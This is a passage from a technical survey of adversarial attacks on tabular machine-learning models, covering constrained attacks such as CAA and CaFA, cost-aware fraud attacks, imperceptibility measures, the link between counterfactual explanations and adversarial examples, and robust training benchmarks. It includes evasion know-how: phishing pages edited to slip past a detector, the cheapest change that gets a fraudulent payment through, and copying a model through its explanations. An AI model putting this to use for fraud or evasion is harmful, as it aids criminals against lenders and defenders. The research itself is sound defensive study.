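| Botnet, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

On the loan data, all three models would have appeared fully robust if tested only with C-PGD, although CAA could defeat two of them almost every time. CAA matched or beat every other attack in 19 of the 20 combinations of data and model. It was also up to five times faster than MoEvA2 alone, because its CAPGD stage handled the easy records. On the botnet data it was slower than MoEvA2 alone, because the CAPGD stage found no successful attacks.

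Some of the remaining robustness came from stopping the search too early. On the botnet data, RLN had 94.0% accuracy against CAA with the usual 100 generations of search. Doubling the generations reduced accuracy to below 40%, and 1,000 generations reduced it to zero. TabTransformer and STG withstood the longest search. They may be robust under these rules, or breaking them may require a different attack.

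Another result also suggests that CAA misses possible attacks. When the distance limit on the loan data rose from 1 to 5, STG's accuracy under attack rose from 38.5% to 48.9%, whereas a perfect search would never do worse with a larger limit.

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) also uses CAPGD and CAA for its tests.

### CaFA

All of these attacks need someone to supply the rules. CaFA, by Ben-Tov and colleagues, mines denial constraints and then attacks in two stages.

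The first stage, TabPGD, handles types and ranges. It scales each step to the range of the column, so age and income move by similar proportions. After each step, it rounds whole-number columns. For a categorical column, it adds up each option's gradients from all the steps so far and picks the option with the largest total, so exactly one option always holds a 1.

CaFA then tries to change fewer columns. It scores each column by multiplying its change by its gradient and dividing by its range. It restores the lowest-scoring column to its original value and runs TabPGD again without changing that column. It repeats these steps until the attack stops improving or reaches 30 rounds.

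In the second stage, the logic solver Z3 looks for a nearby record that satisfies the mined rules. It may change up to half of the columns, starting with those that the fewest rules affect, and CaFA searches for the smallest number of columns that suffices. The table shows how this stage affects attacks on ordinary neural networks, as a percentage of the records. The Adult data come from a task of predicting people's income.

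| Data | Fooled the model, before solver | Valid, before | Both, before | Fooled the model, after solver | Valid, after | Both, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 94.0 | 49.6 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 93.3 | 58.5 |
| Bank | 78.1 | 16.2 | 16.0 | 44.7 | 66.4 | 27.3 |
| Adult | 87.5 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 65.2 | 61.7 | 32.4 |

The solver made many more records valid, but it repairs them without accounting for the model's prediction, so some no longer fooled the model. The overall gain was still substantial. With the same rules, MoEvA2 succeeded on 43.5% of the phishing records, 8.8% of the bank records and 20.5% of the Adult records. Repair after the attack worked much better here than in the FENCE experiments, probably in part because CaFA had changed only a few columns before the solver began.

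On the bank data, CaFA's success rate fell from about 78% to about 30% as the number of mined rules grew. Both better rules and false ones contributed to this drop. Under the rule set used for the table, almost 12% of genuine bank records would count as invalid.

Weak attacks explain most of the robustness that an earlier study attributed to constraints. Its researchers used Valiant's algorithm to mine rules for phishing pages, and their attacks succeeded at most 60% of the time. When Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with the same type of rules, CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time.

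They also tried their attack on 11 real phishing pages, editing the web address and code by hand to match the features CaFA had chosen. Up to about 55% of the pages evaded the detector. A version of CaFA without the mined rules did just as well, because FastADC had missed subtle relations, such as those between the proportions of different kinds of links on a page.

One of the pages needed only three changes: its address had to be one character longer and contain one digit fewer, and its code had to include a function for sending email. Ben-Tov and colleagues put that function in a part of the code that never runs, so the page looked and worked as before. A detector could undo this last change by first removing unused code. Pierazzi and colleagues say an attack on real objects must survive this kind of cleaning.

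## Measuring what a change to a record costs and how visible it is

An attacker who can produce a valid record must still cover the cost of the changes and avoid suspicion. Attacks such as CAPGD and MoEvA2 limit the distance between the original record and the changed one, but this distance doesn't directly measure what the changes cost or how suspicious they look.

### Why a single distance misleads

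Columns have different units, so an increase of 1,000 is small for an annual income in euros but impossible for an age in years. Rescaling every number to run from 0 to 1 removes the units but distorts the comparison with categories. Changing "employed" to "self-employed" changes two one-hot columns by 1 each, a straight-line distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, while raising an income from the lowest in the data to the highest is a distance of only 1. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) points out that a tight limit on distance therefore rules out most changes to categories, while a loose one allows very large changes to numbers.

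Some columns are correlated. People with higher incomes usually spend more, so a record in which both rise is less unusual than one in which income rises and spending falls. A plain Euclidean distance ignores this correlation and gives both changes the same value if the amounts are equal.

Distance also doesn't measure how much effort a change takes. A small increase in declared income may require forged payslips, but an applicant can change the stated purpose of a loan with no effort. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that it is unclear what would make a change to a record imperceptible, and that imperceptibility may not matter. A fraudster who raises a payment from $200 to $2,000 and still gets it through has succeeded, even though the change is large.

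### Five measures

In the table, $x$ is the original record and $x'$ the changed one.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Number of columns changed | $\sum_i \mathbb{1}[x'_i \ne x_i]$ |
| Standardised distance | $\sum_i \lvert x'_i - x_i \rvert / s_i$ |
| Distance weighted by importance | $\lVert v \odot (x' - x) \rVert_2$ |
| Mahalanobis distance | $M = \sqrt{(x'-x)^{\top} V^{-1} (x'-x)}$ |
| Outlier rate | share of changed records with $M > t$ |

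Here $s_i$ is the standard deviation of column $i$, $v$ holds one importance weight per column, and $\odot$ multiplies each weight by the change in its column. The covariance matrix $V$ describes how the columns vary together. The outlier rate measures closeness to real data, using a cutoff $t$ that few genuine records should exceed.

Suppose income and spending each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 gives a Mahalanobis distance of 1.03. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives 4.47, although the straight-line distance is 1.41 in both cases. With two columns and a 5% cutoff, the outlier threshold $t$ is 2.45. If the original record was average in both columns, only the second change makes it an outlier.

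This cutoff assumes normally distributed data, but one-hot columns contain only 0s and 1s. The one-hot columns for each categorical feature also add up to 1 in every record, so $V$ has no inverse and the software has to approximate one.

Other researchers combine measures. Ben-Tov and colleagues designed CaFA to limit both the largest standardised change and the number of columns changed.

### LowProFool

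A loan officer is likely to check an applicant's income more carefully than the number of pets. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, built an attack on this idea. LowProFool looks for a change $r$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x + r,\, t) + \lambda\,\lVert v \odot r \rVert_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the class $t$ that the attacker wants, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for changing important columns. The weight of each column is the absolute value of its correlation with the correct label. The attack takes gradient steps, keeps every column within its range in the data, and returns the successful record with the lowest weighted distance.

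Ballet and colleagues compared it with DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest route across the model's decision boundary. They used neural networks trained on four financial datasets. The distances are averages over successful attacks.

| Data | Success, LowProFool | Success, DeepFool | Distance, LowProFool | Distance, DeepFool | Weighted, LowProFool | Weighted, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
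| German credit | 94.0% | 100% | 0.344 | 0.210 | 0.039 | 0.076 |
| Credit-card default | 85.6% | 99.6% | 0.061 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Australian credit | 96.8% | 100% | 0.710 | 0.500 | 0.210 | 0.263 |
| Lending Club | 94.4% | 99.6% | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.014 | 0.024 |

DeepFool made smaller changes than LowProFool by plain distance on every dataset. LowProFool made smaller changes by weighted distance, which is unsurprising because it minimises that distance. On the Australian data, LowProFool's average weighted change was still about four times the average distance between a customer and the most similar other customer, so it is hard to call those changes small.

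The experiments left out unordered categories such as employment status. The weights also don't measure how hard a column is to change, and one that barely correlates with the label may still be hard to change.

### An attacker who has to make a profit

Kireev and colleagues replaced distance with money. The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of changing each column:

$$c(x, x') = \sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i).$$

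Raising a value can cost more than lowering it. A cost-bounded attacker accepts any feasible record that fools the model and costs at most $\epsilon$. A utility-bounded attacker acts only if

$$g(x') - c(x, x') \ge \tau,$$

where $g$ is the gain from a successful attack and $\tau$ is the smallest acceptable profit. If the changes do not affect the gain, the attacker can spend up to $g(x) - \tau$, so a payment of $2,000 justifies more effort than one of $20.

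The model does not require the correct label to stay the same when a record changes. This suits card fraud, where a payment with a stolen card is fraudulent whichever device sends it, better than loans, where an applicant whose income really rises may deserve a different decision.

They tested the model on three datasets:

| Data | Changes and assumed costs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3,400 Twitter accounts, some of them bots | Likes, retweets, tweets and replies, $0.025 to $2 | Number of followers |
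| 600,000 card payments | Device type $0.10, email domain $0.20, card type $20 | Payment amount |
| 300,000 home-loan applications | 28 of 33 columns, from $0.10 for the hour of application to $1,000 for education | Loan amount |

The attacker could use any positive number or any existing category. The experimenters avoided columns that depend on each other, so these tests did not need rules like the instalment formula.

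Some costs came from darknet prices and others were guesses. For loans, each extra dollar of declared income cost a dollar. To raise a credit score, an applicant could pay someone with a perfect score to share credit, which moved the applicant's score halfway to 1 and cost $10,000 each time:

$$c(x, x') = 10{,}000\,\log_2\frac{1 - x}{1 - x'}.$$

Going from 0.5 to 0.75 therefore costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

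The attack changes one column at a time, choosing the change that moves the model's score furthest per dollar. Half of its successful attacks cost the minimum possible, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum.

With a budget of $10, the attack succeeded on 45.3% of the card payments, averaged over three kinds of model. Changing the card type would have exceeded that budget, so these attacks changed only the device or email domain and cost at most 30 cents. The success rate was 56.6% with a budget of $30 and 56.2% when the attacker only had to break even, so the need to profit gave almost no protection.

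Limiting the cost to the attacker's gain mattered much more on Twitter. The attack there succeeded on 85.4% of accounts with a budget of $10,000, but on only 21.6% under that limit. This result depends on treating each follower as worth a dollar. The loan experiments rest on a similar assumption, that the attacker gains the whole loan.

The simplest defence is to hide every column the attacker can change. This lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 77.3% on the Twitter data, from 75.5% to 68.5% on card payments, and from 68.0% to 55.6% on loans, where guessing gives about 50%.

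Kireev and colleagues also used adversarial training with a separate budget for each record. On the loan data, training against attackers who wanted at least $1 million in profit cut their success by 40% without lowering accuracy. Using the same budget for every record helped little against profit-seeking attackers, and in one case raised their profit. The defender does not need to know the attackers' exact costs, since a model that resists attackers with low costs also resists those with higher ones, but overestimating the costs can leave the model exposed.

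### A fraud case with two possible changes

Suppose a detector blocks a fraudulent payment, and either of two changes would get it through. The fraudster can switch from a credit card to a debit card, or make a phone look like a desktop computer. Each column holds a 0 or a 1, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of payments with a 1. If half of all payments use credit cards and 10% come from phones, the standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3. With the costs that Kireev and colleagues assumed, the two changes compare as follows:

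| Change | Columns changed | Standardised distance | Cost | Profit on a $50 payment | Profit on a $15 payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card type | 1 | 2.0 | $20.00 | $30.00 | −$5.00 |
| Device type | 1 | 3.3 | $0.10 | $49.90 | $14.90 |

An attack that minimises standardised distance changes the card, while a fraudster who wants the most profit changes the device, which is cheaper. An evaluator who considered only the cost of changing the card would wrongly conclude that no fraudster would disguise a $15 payment. A distance limit of 3 would exclude the device change and make the detector look safer than it is.

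Kireev and colleagues suggest including visibility in the same calculation by subtracting the attacker's expected loss due to being caught. On the $50 payment, changing the device is still the better choice unless it raises the chance of being caught by about 40 percentage points more than changing the card does.

### Where the measures disagree

*Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) scored five attacks on several measures. The table shows some of the results for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier. FGSM takes one large gradient step, and C&W is the Carlini-Wagner attack. The numbers are averages and can be compared only within the same dataset and measure. Lower numbers should mean a less visible attack.

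| Data and attack | Columns changed | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, FGSM | 7.4 | 0.78 | 0.14 | 1.69 |
| Diabetes, C&W | 8.0 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Diabetes, DeepFool | 7.4 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.48 |
| Diabetes, LowProFool | 7.4 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 1.35 |
| German credit, FGSM | 4.3 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 1.12 |
| German credit, C&W | 5.0 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 1.07 |
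| German credit, DeepFool | 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.98 |

On the diabetes data, C&W made the smallest changes by every distance measure but altered all eight columns. On the German data, DeepFool's changes were the largest by straight-line and Mahalanobis distance but the smallest by standardised distance, probably because standardised distance covered only numeric columns and DeepFool also changed categories. LowProFool, an attack designed to be inconspicuous, scored little better than FGSM.

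These averages don't measure whether a change makes sense. In one criminal-justice record, DeepFool changed a defendant's age from 80 to 18 but left the age group at "Greater than 45". When it attacked a neural network trained on income data, it changed race in 10% of records and marital status in 17%.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison, covering five attacks, four models and 11 datasets. On Higgs, a physics dataset, FGSM and two related attacks moved records by only 0.19 to 0.25, yet in most cases every changed record was an outlier. On electricity-market data, the same attacks moved records by about 0.89 against logistic regression, but only 60% to 88% of changed records were outliers across the models. The changes to the Higgs records were therefore smaller in distance but left the records less like real data.

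The benchmark also shows that a failed attack can get a perfect score. Against logistic regression on a speech dataset, C&W changed no columns, so its average distance was zero. Ballet and colleagues avoid this problem by averaging only over successful attacks.

He, Stevens and colleagues tried to keep changed records close to real data from the start. They trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a short list of numbers and rebuilds it. Their attack changes those numbers, and they count how many of the successful attacks produce records that still fit the original data. Across six datasets, it produced far fewer outliers than attacks that edit columns directly. The attack needs plenty of training data and a network that rebuilds records accurately. Because the network rebuilds every column, the attack can also alter columns the attacker cannot change,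 so a record that looks typical may still be impossible or too expensive to produce.

*CatBack* (2025), which describes an attack on training data, notes that researchers still have no accepted measure of imperceptibility for tables.

### Evidence from human reviewers

These studies offer little evidence that people notice the changes their scores penalise. Ballet and colleagues used correlations as a proxy for an expert's attention but did not test that proxy with loan officers. In the 2024 study, He and colleagues judged the records themselves, using common knowledge and medical reference ranges.

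Their examples show why such judgements are difficult. The C&W attack raised one 24-year-old's body mass index from 30.2 to 43.2, which is obvious when the two records are side by side. A reviewer would normally see only the altered record, and 43.2 is unusual but possible. The number of changed columns and the distance from the original depend on a record the reviewer may never see. These measures matter more when the reviewer has an earlier version, such as a previous loan application.

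LowProFool raised the same person's index to 67.1, which He and colleagues call unrealistic, and gave another patient the same value. The attack keeps each column within its range in the data, so 67.1 is probably the highest index in the dataset. If so, at least one genuine record contains it.

Dyrmishi and colleagues treat plausibility to a human expert as a separate requirement from validity. In their example, a reported income that does not fit the applicant's job or expenses could prompt a manual check, even if the income itself is ordinary. To test whether any of these scores predicts such checks, researchers would need to mix changed and genuine records and see which ones experienced reviewers question.

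## Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation of a decision describes a nearby record that would have received a different one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. An attacker also looks for a small change that leads to a different decision, so the same search can produce either an explanation or an attack.

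### The shared objective

For a record $x$ and a model with score $f$, Wachter and colleagues look for the record $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \lambda\,\big(f(x') - s\big)^2 + d(x, x'),$$

where $s$ is the target score and $d$ is a distance. They raise $\lambda$ until the score is close enough to the target. The attack DeepFool instead solves

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x' - x\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sign}\,f(x') \ne \mathrm{sign}\,f(x).$$

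For a linear model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, both problems have exact solutions. If $d$ is the squared straight-line distance and the target is the decision boundary, $s = 0$, the two changes are

$$\delta_{CE} = \frac{-f(x)}{1/\lambda + \|w\|_2^2}\,w, \qquad \delta_{DF} = \frac{-f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

They point in the same direction and become identical as $\lambda$ grows. Wachter and colleagues call DeepFool's result "a counterfactual by a different name".

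In practice, counterfactual explanations and adversarial attacks usually measure distance differently. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of the change in each column by that column's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies, and adding up the results. Minimizing this distance tends to change only a few columns, which makes the explanation easier to follow. Most attacks at the time made small changes to many columns.

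### Recourse and gaming in a small credit model

Suppose a lender uses the score $f(x) = 2x_1 + x_2 - 10$ and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. Here $x_1$ is the monthly income left after debts, in hundreds of euros, and $x_2$ is the number of open credit accounts. The score is the log-odds of repayment in past data. Spare income causes repayment, but the number of accounts only correlates with it, because people with long experience managing credit tend to have more accounts.

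An applicant with €300 to spare and two accounts scores −2. The table shows the smallest change that leads to approval when each column changes alone, and the smallest when both change together, measured by straight-line distance.

| Change | Spare income | Accounts | Predicted chance of repayment | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €300 | 2 | 12% | 12% |
| Spare income only | €400 | 2 | 50% | 50% |
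| Accounts only | €300 | 4 | 50% | 12% |
| Both, shortest distance | €380 | 2.4 | 50% | 40% |

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) defines improvement as a response to the model that causes a better true outcome, and gaming as one that changes only the prediction. Earning €100 more is improvement, and advice to do so is genuine recourse, a way for a rejected person to earn a better decision. Opening two accounts is gaming. The shortest change that reverses the decision combines the two, but it can't be carried out because it requires opening 0.4 of an account.

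The method of Wachter and colleagues could recommend either of the first two changes. If the median absolute deviations are €100 for income and three for accounts, the extra income has a distance of 1 and the extra accounts 0.67, so the method recommends opening accounts. If the deviation for accounts is one instead, their distance is 2 and the method recommends earning more. Neither calculation uses information about what causes repayment.

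### How the two differ

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. In their view, either one is a satisfactory explanation if people can interpret the features that changed, as they can with an applicant's income but not with a list of altered pixels. Wachter and colleagues instead distinguish the two by noting that adversarial images often lie slightly outside the range of real images, so they don't describe a possible world.

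Freiesleben (2020) argues in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* that the two differ by definition, because an adversarial example must be misclassified and a counterfactual need not be. An image classifier that is always right would still have counterfactuals, such as a handwritten 3 altered until it really is a 9, but it would have no adversarial examples.

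Freiesleben also requires a counterfactual to be as close as possible to the original input, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker's purpose. If an explanation changed both an applicant's income and gender when changing income alone would have been enough to change the decision, the applicant might wrongly conclude that gender mattered.

The perfect classifier shows that the two definitions differ, but it does not help much in applying them to a real loan. Freiesleben uses the term "adversarial" only where a true answer exists, and nobody knows whether a hypothetical applicant would repay. The record alone may not determine the true answer either. In the credit model, an applicant who earns €100 more and one who falsely claims to earn €100 more submit identical records, but only the first has become more likely to repay.

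König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, argue that advice should improve the person's true outcome as well as the model's score. A lender that promises to approve applicants who raise their score without becoming more likely to repay commits itself to wrong decisions. Without such a promise, applicants may make the recommended changes and still be rejected after the lender updates the model.

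This standard is better suited to advising people than to helping them contest decisions. If a model rejects someone because of their country of origin, they cannot change that, but they may need to know it to contest the decision. König and colleagues therefore recommend giving people other explanations as well. They also accept that gaming a model may be justified when its task is morally questionable.

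### How close the outputs are

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the method of Wachter and colleagues with DeepFool and the C&W attack. Writing $\mu$ for $1/\lambda$, their bound for DeepFool on a linear model is

$$\|x_{CE} - x_{DF}\|_p \le \left\| \frac{s - f(x)}{\mu}\left(I - \frac{ww^\top}{\mu + \|w\|_2^2}\right) + \frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,I \right\|_p \|w\|_p .$$

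The bound for C&W has the same form, with $-c$ in place of $f(x)/\|w\|_2^2$, where $c$ is a setting of the attack. The methods agree exactly only in the limit as $\mu$ approaches zero. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a particular value of $\mu$ for exact agreement, but their derivation drops a factor of $1/\mu$.

The bound can be very loose near that limit. For the applicant in the credit model, with $\mu = 0.1$ and straight-line distance, the two outputs are 0.018 apart, while the bound is 43.8. All experimental results stayed within the bounds, but this alone is weak evidence that the outputs are similar.

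C-CHVAE, which produces counterfactuals, and the natural adversarial example (NAE) attack both search the latent space of a generative network instead of changing the columns directly. If both use the same network and no columns have to stay fixed, their objectives are identical. Their outputs are at most $L(r_1 + r_2)$ apart, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances each method searched in the latent space and $L$ is an upper bound on how much the network can magnify a change.

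The rank correlations in the next table are more informative. They measure how similarly two methods rank the columns by how much they change each one. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The results are for neural networks trained on COMPAS, a criminal-justice dataset, and on the Adult income data.

| Attack | COMPAS, Wachter method | COMPAS, C-CHVAE | Adult, Wachter method | Adult, C-CHVAE |
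|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

Pawelczyk and colleagues found that the type of search affected a method's output more than whether the method was meant to explain or attack. A counterfactual from the Wachter method resembled a DeepFool attack more than it resembled an attack from a generative network. However, they allowed every column to change and gave C-CHVAE and NAE the same generative network. Real recourse methods usually rule out changes such as a lower age, so the changes they recommend would probably look less like an unrestricted attack.

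*ATEX-CF* (2026) uses techniques from attacks on graph neural networks to choose which added links to include in a counterfactual explanation of a node's class.

### What plausibility and causal knowledge change

Wachter and colleagues showed that counterfactual explanations depend heavily on the distance measure and the feasibility constraints. They trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, an entrance exam and race, then asked what changes to one black student's data would have produced an average prediction. With plain straight-line distance, the counterfactual changed the race column from 1 to −0.3, which is meaningless. When they allowed only 0 or 1 in that column, the counterfactual raised the student's earlier grade average from 3.3 to an impossible 5.3.

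After the columns were scaled, the counterfactual had a grade average of 3.4, an exam score of 33.4 instead of 28, and race changed to white. Nobody can act on the change of race, but it is evidence that the prediction depended on race.

Searching the latent space of a generative network, as C-CHVAE does, can also keep counterfactuals realistic. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) applies this approach to images, where ordinary gradient searches tend to produce adversarial examples. However, people can still use plausible counterfactuals to game a model. An applicant with €300 to spare and four accounts may look entirely ordinary. NAE also uses a generative network to make its attacks look natural.

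Preventing gaming requires knowledge of causes. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the model's decision, $Y$ the true outcome and $do(a)$ the act of carrying out action $a$, including its effects on other columns. Causal recourse looks for the cheapest action that meets the first of these conditions, and improvement-focused recourse for the cheapest that meets the second:

$$P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t, \qquad P(Y = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t.$$

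König and colleagues compared both with ordinary counterfactuals on four simulated or partly simulated datasets. Where gaming was possible and easy, only the improvement-focused method reliably led to improvement, and the other two had improvement rates close to zero. In a hiring example, the other methods recommended only that applicants polish their profiles on the code-sharing site GitHub, for instance by adding contributions. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or gaining experience.

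An improvement guarantee can also provide an approval guarantee. If the average score after an action equals the probability of improvement, $\gamma$, then at least a fraction $(\gamma - t)/(1 - t)$ of people will score above the approval threshold $t$, because nobody can score above 1 and rejected people score at most $t$. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $t = 0.5$, the lender approves at least 90% of them.

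The improvement-focused advice took more effort to follow, but other models trained on the same data also classified its results favorably nearly every time, which they seldom did for the other methods. The experiments assumed correct causal knowledge, which a real lender rarely has.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) proved in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* that advice relying on columns that do not cause the outcome may stop working once people follow it and the model is retrained. Suppose half of the applicants with €300 of spare income and four accounts opened two of those accounts to gain approval. They repay 12% of the time and the others 50%, so the average is 31%. A lender that retrains on this data and still requires a 50% chance of repayment will reject the whole group, including people who never gamed the model. Applicants who raised their spare income to €400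 still repay 50% of the time, so the lender will still approve them.

Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, build this feedback into training. For a linear model, they calculate how people will respond to the recommended actions, update both their column values and their true outcomes, and retrain until the model stops changing. They prove that this process converges if changes take enough effort. On real and partly simulated credit data, the resulting models gave people less reason to manipulate columns that do not cause repayment. The method needs a causal graph and an estimate of the effort each action takes.

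### Explanations that help attackers

A counterfactual for a fraud or intrusion alert shows what changes would avoid the alert, so an attacker who can make those changes can use it to evade detection. *Tabular Diffusion based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) generates records that a detector would classify as normal traffic so that analysts can turn them into defensive rules, but an intruder with the same records could imitate them.

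Explanations can also reveal the model. If the lender gave the applicant in the credit model the exact shortest change, the new record would be €380 and 2.4 accounts. The change is perpendicular to the boundary and ends on it, so the applicant could work out the complete rule, $2x_1 + x_2 = 10$, from one explanation. A rounded answer, or one that changes a single column, would reveal less.

Copying a more complex model takes more queries but works on the same principle. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, reports that offering several different counterfactuals makes a model easier to copy. In one attack, the attacker requests a counterfactual and then a counterfactual of that record, which gives points on both sides of the boundary. Another attack reconstructs decision trees and random forests, often with far fewer queries than an older method. *Models That Are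 Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) describes how attackers can use past explanations to choose new queries and build a surrogate model.

These studies mostly measure how well an attacker can copy a model, not how many fraudulent records then get through. Copying is still a danger, because attacks computed on the copy often work on the original model too.

Counterfactuals can leak private information. *XposedMIA* (2026) uses the distance to a counterfactual to guess whether a person's record was in the training data. Its guesses were right 84.8% of the time on the Purchase-100 dataset but no better than chance on Adult.

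### Robust models and the cost of recourse

If no change smaller than $\epsilon$ can turn a rejection into an approval, honest applicants also have to change by at least $\epsilon$. Suppose the lender in the credit model raises the passing score from 0 to 1. The applicant now needs three new accounts instead of two to game the model, but an honest applicant needs €150 more a month instead of €100.

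Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured this effect on the German credit, Adult and COMPAS datasets. They adversarially trained models with budgets from 0.02 to 0.3, then ran four recourse methods on them. Recourse always required larger changes to the record than on the ordinary model, and the gap grew with the training budget. Above a budget of 0.2, the share of searches that found an approved record fell to about zero on average.

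The cost increase is stronger evidence than the failed searches, because Krishna and colleagues limited how long each search could run, and a longer one might have succeeded. Their theorems bound the difference in cost but do not prove that it must be higher for robust models. They measured cost as straight-line distance, which may not match the effort people have to make.

The increase in recourse costs may be avoidable. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, found that adversarial training with adaptive attack sizes made models more robust with little effect on the cost of recourse. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses counterfactuals during training, with limits on which features people can change, and reports more plausible explanations and greater robustness.

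A lender that knows which columns people can game could also make the model robust to changes in those columns alone. If the lender in the credit model treated everyone as having two accounts, opening new ones would have no effect, and the honest applicant would still need only €100 more. However, the lender would lose the information that the number of accounts provides about applicants who had not gamed the model. Kireev and colleagues' loan tests showed that this loss can be large.

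## Robust training and benchmarks for tabular models

Hiding every column an attacker can change also hides useful information from the model. Adversarial training keeps those columns and trains the model on altered records. The objective is the same as for graphs, except that the inner attack must leave each record valid:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big],$$

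Here $h_\theta$ is the model, $\ell$ is its loss and $\Delta(x)$ is the set of valid changes within the distance limit.

Training on impossible records can teach a model a defence that fails against realistic attacks. Suppose the training attack cuts a loan from 10,000 to 9,000 but leaves the old instalment in place. The model may learn to treat a mismatched instalment as the sign of an attack, which is no help against an attacker who updates both values. *Colliding with Adversaries at ECML-PKDD 2025 Model Robustness Competition 1st Prize Solution* (2025) argues that training data must closely resemble the attack the model will face. The winning team built an approximate copy of the organisers' attack from its published description, but real attackers don't publish descriptions of their attacks.

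The attack also has to be fast, because it runs throughout training. Ten steps of a gradient attack such as CAPGD make each update take about eleven times as much computation. *DeepTrust* (2025), which detects Android malware from binary features, adapts a faster training method from image models. Provable guarantees are a possible alternative, but *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that they often scale poorly to tables with many columns of different kinds.

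Adding synthetic records gives the model more examples to learn from. The simplest method, Cutmix, takes two real records of the same class and combines half the columns of one with the remaining columns of the other. The result can break the dataset's rules and may need repair. For example, a loan amount from one applicant and an instalment from another will rarely fit the loan formula. Records from generative networks often break the rules too.

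### TabularBench

*Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared more than 200 neural networks on five datasets. The last column of the table shows the share of records in the class an attacker would want to escape, such as phishing addresses or loans the model should reject.

| Data | Records | Columns | Rules | Attacker's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 | 20% |
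| Phishing | 11,430 | 63 | 14 | 50% |
| Intensive care | 91,713 | 186 | 31 | 9% |
| Botnet | 198,128 | 756 | 360 | 0.7% |
| Malware | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 | 55% |

The experiments used five architectures. TabTransformer and TabNet use attention to weigh columns against each other. RLN adjusts the regularization penalty on each weight separately, STG learns which columns to ignore, and VIME is first trained to fill in hidden values.

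The benchmark includes adversarial training and six defences that add synthetic records, which can also be combined with adversarial training. The six are Cutmix, three generative adversarial networks (WGAN, TableGAN and CTGAN), an autoencoder called TVAE, and GOGGLE, which learns a graph of how columns depend on each other. Each training batch contained equal numbers of real and synthetic records. In adversarial training, the attack altered half of the real records and half of the synthetic ones.

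Every model was then attacked with CAA, which runs CAPGD and then an evolutionary search. The table shows accuracy under attack in per cent, without synthetic data. "Before" means ordinary training and "after" means adversarial training.

| Model | Loans, before | Loans, after | Phishing, before | Phishing, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after | Botnet, before | Botnet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
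| TabTransformer | 7.9 | 70.3 | 8.9 | 56.7 | 45.9 | 65.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| RLN | 0.0 | 63.0 | 10.8 | 56.2 | 60.9 | 66.6 | 94.1 | 97.1 |
| VIME | 2.4 | 10.4 | 49.5 | 69.8 | 50.3 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 94.0 |
| STG | 53.6 | 12.1 | 58.0 | 90.0 | 50.3 | 45.2 | 95.3 | 95.1 |
| TabNet | 0.4 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 91.8 | 5.3 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

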